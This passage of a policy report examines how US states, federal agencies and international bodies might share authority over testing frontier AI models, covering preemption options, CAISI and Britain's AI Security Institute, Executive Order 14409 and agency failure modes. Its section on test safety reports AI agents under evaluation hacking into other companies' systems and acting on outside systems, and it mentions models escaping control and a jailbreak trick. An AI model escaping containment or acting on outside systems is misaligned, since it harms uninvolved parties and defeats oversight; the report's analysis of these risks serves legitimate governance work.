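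California also has trouble using SB 53 to get useful information from an unwilling company. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its risk management only briefly and in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

### One rule under each legal option

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can write it in several ways, and one hypothetical rule can show how they differ.

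Suppose federal law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. State A requires a report to its own officials within 24 hours, and State B requires one within 15 days, the period in a Utah bill that failed this year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). At noon on Monday, a developer that operates in both states learns that someone has stolen a model's weights.

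If Congress says nothing about preemption, courts generally displace a state rule only when it conflicts with the federal one. The developer can meet all three deadlines, so all three rules stand.

Under **ceiling preemption**, federal law displaces both state rules, including the stricter one. The developer reports to Commerce by noon on Thursday. Officials in State A may hear nothing unless the federal law gives them a right to see the report.

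Under **floor preemption**, State A's rule stays in force because it is stricter, and State B's is preempted. The developer reports to State A by noon on Tuesday and to Commerce by Thursday.

Under **compliance equivalence**, a developer that meets the federal rule also counts as meeting any equal or weaker state rule. Here it has the same effect on the developer as a floor, but State B's rule stays in force. If the developer reports to nobody, State B can still penalise it under state law. If Congress later repeals the federal rule, State B's deadline applies again without a new vote in the state legislature.

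**Time-limited preemption** adds an expiry date to one of the other forms. Under a three-year ceiling, neither state could enforce its deadline until the fourth year.

| Option | State A's 24-hour rule | State B's 15-day rule | Reports the developer must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preemption clause | Stands | Stands | State A in 24 hours, Commerce in 72 hours, State B in 15 days |
| Ceiling | Void | Void | Commerce in 72 hours |
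| Floor | Stands | Void | State A in 24 hours, Commerce in 72 hours |
| Compliance equivalence | Stands | Stands, but the federal report satisfies it | State A in 24 hours, Commerce in 72 hours |
| Three-year ceiling | Void for three years | Void for three years | Commerce in 72 hours, then all three again |

Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may bar states from legislating in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. That scheme may still be weak. If Congress set a 30-day deadline and barred states from requiring a shorter one, residents of both states would be worse protected than they are under their own laws.

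### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The first serious attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in return. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the president's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy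 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

He is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but political pressure can still influence state legislation. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was categorically opposed to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

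The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it offered the states a real federal system, with reporting and audit duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment. By DLA Piper's account, these federal duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not acted by then, the states would have regained their powers, but the federal system would have ended.

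The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would turn the three state frontier laws into national standards. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. States would have kept their power over how people use AI after deployment, along with general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights.

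Bullock thinks Congress should want most of that federal system. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and minimum standards for frameworks, which would address the weaknesses he sees in Illinois's and California's laws. The federal government also needs years to build expertise, so he wants it to begin before a crisis.

But he would not accept the draft's preemption clause in return. Courts would probably judge a state law by what it does rather than how it is worded. Suppose State A rewrote its reporting rule as a ban on selling any model whose developer had failed to report a pre-release incident within 24 hours. The rule would still control how developers handled incidents, so a court would probably strike it down. Bullock relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain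 meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

Read this way, the clause would reach well beyond catastrophic risk. Bullock expects it to displace parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws, and perhaps rules to protect children from chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He worries more about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. Congress rarely passes AI laws, so a framework that is adequate in 2026 could stay in place long after it was out of date.

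He prefers one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on transparency, incidents and audits only where it creates federal rules on the same subjects. This seems fair if the federal rules are at least as strong. It would leave in place the child-safety laws that the draft put at risk without offering a federal replacement.

More than 200 state legislators asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption clause altogether. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The parties were almost evenly represented, although preemption is often described as a Republican cause.

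The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, moved much closer to Bullock's bargain. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft's preemption but now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office.

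Rep. Lori Trahan's office says section 9 is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the word "new" could cause trouble, because a state could argue that its duties were already law when Congress acted. If the sponsors want to displace the three laws, they should list them in the bill.

The July bill would restrict what states can do next. Section 9(b) would probably prevent California's legislature from enacting the compulsory verification that the state's November report recommended. AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving because most of its duties fall on auditors rather than developers.

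On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary that makes section 9(b) a floor. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones. She has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Under this version, California could enact its verification plan if somebody decided it was more protective than the federal rule.

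### One rulebook or a state backstop

The industry argues for a ceiling on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

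Even if the estimate is right, it has little to do with frontier testing. Most state AI laws deal with particular uses, such as hiring or political advertising, and section 9(b) would leave those laws alone. Only three states have frontier laws of this kind, and those laws overlap heavily. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned in December that inconsistent rules are hardest on smaller businesses, as Keith reported. His concern is reasonable for AI policy as a whole, but the frontier laws put their heaviest duties only on large developers.

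The industry has a better argument about future state laws. A developer could meet three similar laws without much trouble, but ten states might each define an incident differently. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise find that federal action is easiest after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. A federal floor would remove some of these differences, because developers could ignore every weaker state rule, but stricter state rules could still differ from one another.

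The strongest argument for the states is that federal officials may fail to act. A Commerce Secretary could delay the rules, write weak ones or decline to enforce them, and under a ceiling no state could fill the gap. Trahan's bills address part of this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal duties. Her office says this keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure. But attorneys general can't enforce rules that Commerce never writes.

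A gap between state and federal duties could appear even if Commerce does its job. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that the July bill would preempt state laws immediately, while a market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. The bill allows 180 days for the licensing rules. If Commerce took another year to license a verifier, and developers then took the full year they are allowed to hire one, the federal verification duty would start two and a half years after the bill became law. Developers could be free of Illinois's audit duty throughout, though the bill's separate compliance audit might fill part of the gap.

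Congress could fix this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Illinois's audit would then continue until a licensed verifier was working in each company. Developers would never face two versions of the same audit, and those who wanted less oversight would no longer benefit from federal delay.

Carson also objects that the July version has no expiry date. Trahan's office said in June that it had included a three-year limit to force Congress to revisit the subject. But Fiefia, who opposes a freeze, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of the three frontier laws. So there is some agreement that the federal government should lead, and the argument is mostly about what protects people if it doesn't.

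### Giving federal work to states that qualify

Congress could also take authority over a subject and let individual states earn part of it back. The United States already does this for radioactive materials and water pollution.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can transfer authority over certain radioactive materials to a state, including materials that hospitals use to treat cancer and construction firms use to inspect welds. Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act has allowed such transfers since 1959, and about 40 states, known as Agreement States, now license and inspect the users of these materials.

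For a state to qualify, its governor must certify that it has an adequate radiation programme and wants the responsibility. The NRC must then find that the programme protects public health and safety and is compatible with its own. The NRC decides rule by rule how closely states must follow its regulations. State rules on basic radiation limits must be essentially the same as the federal ones, but some other state rules may be stricter.

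The NRC reviews each state's programme about every four years. The reviewers, who include staff from other Agreement States, look at staffing and training, the quality of inspections and licences, and the state's response to incidents. If they find serious weaknesses, the NRC can watch the state more closely or put its programme on probation. It can also suspend or end the agreement after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, if the state has failed to act, the NRC can suspend the agreement without notice or a hearing. A state can also return its authority voluntarily, as Idaho did in 1991.

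The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does something similar under the Clean Water Act, which requires factories and sewage plants to have a permit before discharging pollution into rivers. A state that wants to issue the permits submits a description of its programme and a statement from its attorney general that state law provides the necessary powers, including those to inspect sites and penalise violations. The EPA must approve an adequate programme, and nearly every state now has an approved one. States may set stricter limits than the federal ones, but not weaker ones.

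The EPA can object to a single permit without taking over the state's whole programme. It also reviews states' enforcement roughly every five years. If a state's programme no longer meets the federal requirements, the EPA holds a public hearing and gives the state up to 90 days to correct the problem before withdrawing approval. The agency has been very reluctant to withdraw approval, partly because it would then have to issue all the state's permits itself. A federal agency needs enough staff to take over a state's work if its threat to do so is to be convincing.

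### Whether any state could qualify to test frontier models

An AI version would need its own entry criteria. A state would have to show that it had the legal right to test models before release, specialists in each risk it wanted to cover, secure computers, and protection from political pressure by local companies. For some biological and nuclear tests, its staff would also need federal security clearances. Tests can go out of date within months, so yearly reviews would make more sense than reviews every four years.

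No state meets those criteria for catastrophic-risk testing today. California comes closest because it has begun to write criteria for verifiers, but SB 53 doesn't give it a right to test models. New York has an agency with some power to write rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He doubts even more that Illinois could run a technical audit programme for companies in other states.

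A large state such as California could afford to run its own safety tests. The federal testing centre has $10 million to $15 million a year, depending on whether one uses the Associated Press' figure or that of Trahan's office. If a state hired 25 specialists at a full cost of $400,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year before paying for computing power. Recruiting the specialists would be harder than funding them, because the state would compete for them with the developers and the federal government.

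The bigger problem is that frontier models don't fit the work the NRC gives to states. Agreement States oversee thousands of local users, such as hospitals, where it helps for an inspector to know the area. The NRC keeps nuclear power plants for itself, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that it stations two inspectors at each one. The plants are few, complicated and capable of harming people far away, and so are frontier models. California would also be tempted to go easy on the companies it hosts.

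States could more reasonably qualify to run compliance checks. A California office would be close to most developers and could interview their staff after an incident. The federal government could accept a qualified state's findings, repeat a sample of the checks each year, and take the work back if it found problems the state had missed.

### Who decides that a state rule is stricter

Under conditional delegation, the NRC or the EPA decides what a state may change. A federal floor also needs someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective," and Trahan's November version still leaves open who that would be, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out before the December debate.

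Suppose State A requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours, while the federal government allows 72. If the rules are otherwise identical, State A's is stricter. But if State A also makes the developer publish its report immediately, while the federal rule keeps it confidential until the developer has fixed the problem, reasonable officials could disagree about which rule protects the public better. People in State A would learn about the danger sooner, but so would anyone who wanted to exploit it.

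The answer also depends on whether the referee compares whole laws or single duties. If it compares whole laws, State A could lose its useful deadline because of its risky publication rule, or keep the risky rule because of the deadline. If it compares one duty at a time, the deadline stands and only the publication rule is in dispute. Comparing single duties seems better for testing law, where audits, reports and frameworks serve different purposes. But a developer may then have to follow the strictest version of every duty from several states, a combination that no legislature voted for.

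Each possible referee has a weakness. If states judged their own laws, few would find one too weak to stand. The Commerce Department knows more about AI testing, but it answers to a president who may want fewer state rules, as the current one does. Courts are more independent, but they work slowly, know little about AI testing and might disagree with one another for years, leaving developers unsure which deadline they had to meet.

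The Clean Air Act offers a partial answer. When California wants its own limits on vehicle emissions, the state decides whether its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant a waiver unless it finds that decision arbitrary or one of two other legal objections applies. These limits on the EPA haven't kept politics out of the process. The agency withdrew a California waiver in 2019 under one administration and restored it in 2022 under the next.

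For AI, Congress could let the state decide first whether its rule protects the public at least as well as the federal one, with written reasons for each duty. A single federal court would hear any challenge within a fixed time. The state rule would apply in the meantime, and the challenger would have to show that it was less protective. A rule that forced early publication of a safeguard's weakness would need an exception, because a later ruling couldn't make the information secret again. The court should be able to suspend the publication duty within days and leave the 24-hour report to officials in place.

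## Preparing the central body and checking its work after the transfer

Congress could give a federal agency power over AI testing in a single vote, but the agency would need much longer to hire specialists, obtain the models and build secure places to test them. The United States and Britain each have a public testing body that could take on more authority. At the end of 2026, Britain's is much closer to being ready, and the American one is less ready than it was in the spring.

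### A readiness list

Certifying the agency's capacity requires evidence that people outside the agency can check. Otherwise a minister could grant or delay certification for political reasons.

| What the body needs | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Its testers find most of the dangerous abilities that another team has hidden in trial models |
| Computing power | It can run its largest test without borrowing the developer's machines |
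| Access to weights and to models used only inside the company | A law or contract grants both, and the body has used them at least once |
| Secure facilities | An outside inspector confirms that it can protect model weights and secret data, and can contain an AI agent during a test |
| Protected funding | It has several years' money that officials can't withdraw because they dislike a result |
| Independence | The director has a fixed term, and anyone who dismisses the director must give a lawful reason |
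| Duty to publish | A statute sets a date for each report and allows only narrow redactions |

The trial with hidden abilities is the most informative sign, because the others show only that an agency has the means to test well. Suppose a certifier gives the agency ten models, each with a hidden ability, and requires it to find at least eight of those abilities. An agency that finds 80% of hidden abilities on average would pass about 68% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 5% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to seven would raise those chances to 88% and 17%. The trial should also include harmless models, so that an agency can't pass by flagging everything.

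Access to internal models matters because a company may use a model for its own research well before selling it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that at that stage thieves could steal the weights, staff could misuse the model, or the model could escape control. Her safeguards were designed for a possible government-run AI project, whose technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list.

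A public tester could use the same schedule, but how often it tested would depend on how large an increase triggered a new round. In the company frameworks she reviewed, OpenAI tested after each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase. A 16-fold increase would require four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's.

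### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI has a skilled but small staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the agency's technical talent is widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

CAISSI's funding is small and partly temporary. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a two-year federal loan of $10 million brings this year's total to about $15 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISSI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow the bill to authorise. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let CAISSI do slightly more of its current work. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still ignore its findings.

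The US testing body has little protection from political pressure. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. He was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In November, the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its parent body, was still serving as the testing body's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

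CAISI used to publish results that anyone could examine. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a political reading of a technical study, but readers could check it against the figures.

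In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI had not resumed publishing them by November. It still tests models internally and publishes general guidance for developers, but the public can't learn from that guidance whether a particular model is dangerous. Since June, CAISSI and two security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

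Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen, which makes the duty to publish important, because outsiders can detect pressure on a tester more easily when they know what it found and when.

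CAISSI also had little say when the government suspended two Anthropic models in June. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but that the outcome depended more on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and CAISSI again played only a minor role. So a central body can have competent testers and still lack real authority.

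### Executive Order 14409

The June order came out of a dispute over how long the government should have with a new model before its public release. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported that one draft allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period such as 14 days. The president postponed the signing on 21 May, saying the order could have been "a blocker", and signed a 30-day version on 2 June.

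The text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and gives them 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to its model, ask whether the model is covered, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next.

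The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify.

The scheme could still improve government testing. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by companies, and that agencies now felt ready to test a model on their own. If outsiders could confirm this, it would be a sign that the agencies are ready.

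An official confirmed that the Trump administration's framework for testing AI models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

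The central body has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It should still publish its procedure, because a small developer needs to know how to apply, how long the review lasts and how to dispute a result.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company has sued to overturn that decision. Liu's Federation of American Scientists proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would let a rejected company show that officials had treated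 it differently.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute does better on funding, staff and visible results. The only figures found for this report are comparisons with CAISSI. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and Transformer's implies slightly less than $90 million. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

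OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found. This is good evidence that the institute finds real problems. It is weaker evidence about CAISSI, because CAISSI may have reported its findings privately and the developers chose what to include in the reports.

The institute also depends on the developers for access. A company can choose which models the institute sees, when and for how long. The British government could fix this by giving the institute a legal right to test a company's models, including those that only the company's staff use, without giving it power over releases. Until then, even if the institute has a good record with the models it receives, nobody can tell from that record what it would find in the models it doesn't receive.

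The institute is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links appear to have helped its findings reach other agencies, which supports the argument for bringing CAISSI closer to the White House. But the institute had built its staff and record before anyone asked it to take on binding authority, while CAISSI has had neither stable leadership nor a public record since June. Britain has the more capable tester, though nothing guarantees that a future government will leave the institute alone.

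### How many models an agency can test

An agency with enough staff to complete a year's evaluations can still miss deadlines. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 20 frontier models a year and a ten-person team needs six weeks for a full evaluation. A team that works 46 weeks a year can finish between seven and eight evaluations.

With $10 million, the agency could hire 25 specialists at $400,000 each, form two teams of ten, and finish about 15 of the 20 evaluations. With $20 million, it could form four teams and have time for 30.

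The larger agency would still not finish any evaluation within 30 days, because each one takes 42. More teams would let it test more models at once but would not shorten each test, though larger teams might. If a team of 20 people could finish an evaluation in 28 days, two such teams could complete 23 a year. But if three models arrived in the same week, the third would have to wait for a free team, and its evaluation would end on day 56.

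Stopping a test early matters most when testers leave the hardest work until last. They might start with standard questions and spend the later weeks on better prompting, extra tools and retraining. The table assumes that 2% of models are dangerous, that the agency never flags a safe one, and that it catches more of the dangerous ones the longer it tests.

| Time allowed | Part of the six-week evaluation finished | Dangerous models found | Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous |
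|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | One third | 30% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | About 70% | 60% | 0.8% |
| 90 days | All of it | 80% | 0.4% |

A clean result after 14 days lowers the chance of danger only from 2% to 1.4%. The test becomes a formality if the developer may then release the model anyway, as OpenAI's blueprint would allow. It may do harm if customers or judges treat the clean result as proof of safety. With 90 days, a model could wait almost seven weeks for an available team and still get a complete evaluation.

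The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. The agencies could keep testing in between, but the order gives them no right to that extra time.

A longer deadline delays safe models too, so giving the agency earlier access would often be better. If it started on a partly trained version six weeks before the final one was ready, it could prepare its tools and do much of the slow work in advance. It would then have to repeat the important tests on the final version, because an ability can appear late in training.

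### Whether moving a test makes it safer

An AI test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that an agent that fails at its task may try another approach during the same test, including one the testers did not expect. Testers may also relax some safeguards on purpose to see what the model would do without them. Both the new attempts and the relaxed safeguards make the test more informative and more dangerous.

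Moving a test to a government laboratory doesn't make it safe. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Agents under test at a contractor and at Britain's AI Security Institute also acted on outside systems. Lu lists weaknesses in recent incidents, including unclear permissions, inadequate monitoring and failure to stop or escalate. A public laboratory can have any of these problems.

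The number of known escapes does not show who tests most safely. Developers run most of the tests, so they would probably have the most escapes even if they were the most careful. Suppose a developer has four escapes in 10,000 test runs and a public institute has one in 500. The institute's escape rate is five times the developer's, even though it has fewer escapes.

A transfer could increase the total risk at first. If the developer keeps testing and the agency repeats its work, AI agents get more chances to escape. The agency may also need its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second target. Government laboratories have some advantages, including guarded buildings and no pressure to launch a product, but a statutory deadline can also lead an agency to rush.

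Outside inspectors should therefore check the agency's containment before it receives any models. Under the voluntary practices that CAISSI helped write, developers should confirm containment before agents resume work and notify the government of incidents. When the government runs the test, it has to notify somebody else of incidents, and a separate body should investigate them. Congress should also decide in advance who pays for any damage. American law protects the government from many claims over officials' policy choices, so people harmed by a federal test might find it harder to get compensation than people harmed by a company's test.

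### How a central body can fail

A central body that is ready on the day of the transfer may not stay ready. It may come to depend on the industry it tests, give in to political pressure, fall behind in its work or lose its expert staff.

Capture by the industry can be hard to recognise because developers and testers also have good reasons to cooperate. OpenAI has urged the government to protect CAISSI and increase its funding. A tester that relies on developers to defend its budget has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that CAISSI is lenient. Staff moves between the agency and the companies are a poor sign of capture, since state bank examiners who often left for jobs in finance were stricter. A better sign is that another tester keeps finding dangers the agency missed.

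Political interference can make a tester too lenient or too harsh. Officials might hide a bad result for a favoured company and publicise one for a company they dislike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. Some tests do need secrecy, but secrecy also protects officials who interfere.

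CAISSI's parent, the Commerce Department, may add to the pressure because its main job is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISSI there could improve several items on the readiness list at once. A security agency would have similar advantages, but analysts told the Hindustan Times that it would be less likely to make findings public. If Congress chose a security agency anyway, that agency would need a stronger duty to publish.

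A backlog may not show up in the number of finished tests, because an overworked agency can shorten each one. The public should therefore see how many hours testers spent on each model and which parts of the planned test they left out. If the number of finished tests held steady while the hours per model fell, that would be a warning sign.

Lost expertise may do the most damage after a successful transfer. Developers might cut their own testing once an agency has the final say, so if the agency's best staff left, neither side would know the models well. Testing methods also become outdated quickly. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests of flight-booking agents checked only whether the agent had made the right booking, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agency that used such a test for years would keep producing results but become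 less able to find dangerous behavior.

The agency's own staff are often the first to notice these problems. For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical workers to raise safety concerns, which must be resolved as well as recorded. A representative would speak for the worker to preserve anonymity. She would also separate the people who measure risks from those who manage them, and give a board of technical experts binding authority over major decisions. Each of these ideas would suit a testing agency.

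### Repeat tests by a second body

The most direct check on an agency is for someone else to repeat its tests. Suppose the agency runs 20 tests a year and underestimates a model's abilities in four of them. If a second body repeats five of the 20, chosen at random, it has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. If it repeats ten, the chance is 96%. The second body should use its own methods, since repeating a weak test would give the same wrong answer.

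The research centres that Liu would use for the NSA's cyber assessments include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. This makes them a good check on capture by developers, but a weaker one on political interference, because the Defense Department sponsors them. A second tester with independent funding would be a better check on political interference, even if it couldn't see classified material.

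Private auditors don't fill this gap yet. According to CNA, the companies in the White House accord aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. In those reviews, directors would be checking their own companies, not the government's work.

### Courts and constitutional limits

Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer may still be able to sue under other laws, but it can't rely on the order's terms if an agency keeps a model for too long or leaks its weights. A law that gave an agency control over releases would need to require written reasons for each decision and provide a quick way to challenge it in court. Judges can check whether the agency followed its procedure, considered the evidence and treated similar companies alike, but they can't repeat a test on a model, so they are more useful against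 political interference than against weak science.

A licensing system would also have to survive constitutional challenges. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that it probably could if Congress designed it carefully. They are sympathetic to licensing, and Scher works for the campaign group MIRI, but they take the legal obstacles seriously.

The main issue is free speech. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In the 1990s, a federal district court accepted that licensing rules for encryption software restrained the speech of the software's author, but the case produced no binding precedent. Later courts have considered the extent to which a piece of software functions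 as a tool.

Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it might allow a licensing system with good procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law that lacked them. The Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor must prove the film is unprotected, and that the courts must rule promptly. If those rules applied to AI, an agency with too few testers couldn't legally hold models indefinitely while it worked through a backlog.

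A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend than a limit on releasing a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. By the same reasoning, the government could have trouble stopping a private evaluator from publishing its conclusions about a model, though it might have a stronger case for blocking technical details that would help an attacker.

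Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authorisation before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. So an agency probably could not turn the voluntary scheme into a licensing system on its own. Ordinary rulemaking might also be too slow for AI, so the statute should set out a faster way to update the tests.

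A developer may be entitled to a fair procedure before the government refuses it a licence. Mark and Scher consider this a small risk, but advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when. For example, a law could say that applying for a licence guarantees a hearing but not approval, and that an existing licence remains valid until the agency proves a reason to withdraw it.

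### Taking authority back

A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, forces legislators to review an agency's record. It works badly as the only remedy, because a failing agency keeps its power until that date and a good one may lose it in an unrelated political fight.

Congress could also set conditions for removing a function sooner, as it has for states that license nuclear materials. It would have to move the failed function to an interim holder without the same weakness.

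| Failure | Sign that outsiders can see | Function to move | Interim holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A second tester repeatedly finds dangers that the agency missed | Judging results | An independent public board |
| Political interference | Reports stop, or leaders leave without a stated lawful reason | Judging and publishing results | The same board, with court review |
| Backlog | Tests get shorter, or more of them remain unfinished at release | Running routine tests | Licensed verifiers that the state assigns |
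| Lost expertise | The agency fails repeated trials with hidden abilities | Designing and running the affected tests | A research centre or another public tester |

None of these functions should return to the developer just because the agency has failed. The developer's bias was a reason for the transfer, and it would remain. If no qualified substitute existed, the government could limit how widely developers released their most capable models until one did. That would put pressure on both developers and the government to help rebuild the agency.

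Neither the agency nor the department that oversees it should decide whether the agency has failed. For a federal agency, the Government Accountability Office could decide, using figures the agency has to publish. One failed trial shouldn't be enough, because any tester will miss some dangers. Two failed trials within a year would be stronger evidence. If passing a trial means finding at least eight of ten hidden abilities, an agency that finds 80% of them on average would fail two trials in a row about 10% of the time, while one that finds half would do so about 89% of the time.

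Opponents of testing could exploit a take-back rule by cutting the agency's budget and then complaining about the backlog. Congress can make this less tempting by tying the budget to the number of models the agency has to test. It could also require the Government Accountability Office to say whether a failure came from poor management or a lack of money. If the cause was a lack of money, the interim holder would need the missing money as well, or it would soon have the same backlog.

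## Moving authority to an international body

Congress can decide how much authority over testing the American states keep because federal law overrides state law. No institution has that power over countries, so an international body can take on a testing function only if governments agree to hand it over. The members of the European Union have handed over the most authority, and their arrangement has now been operating for a short time.

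### What moved to Brussels

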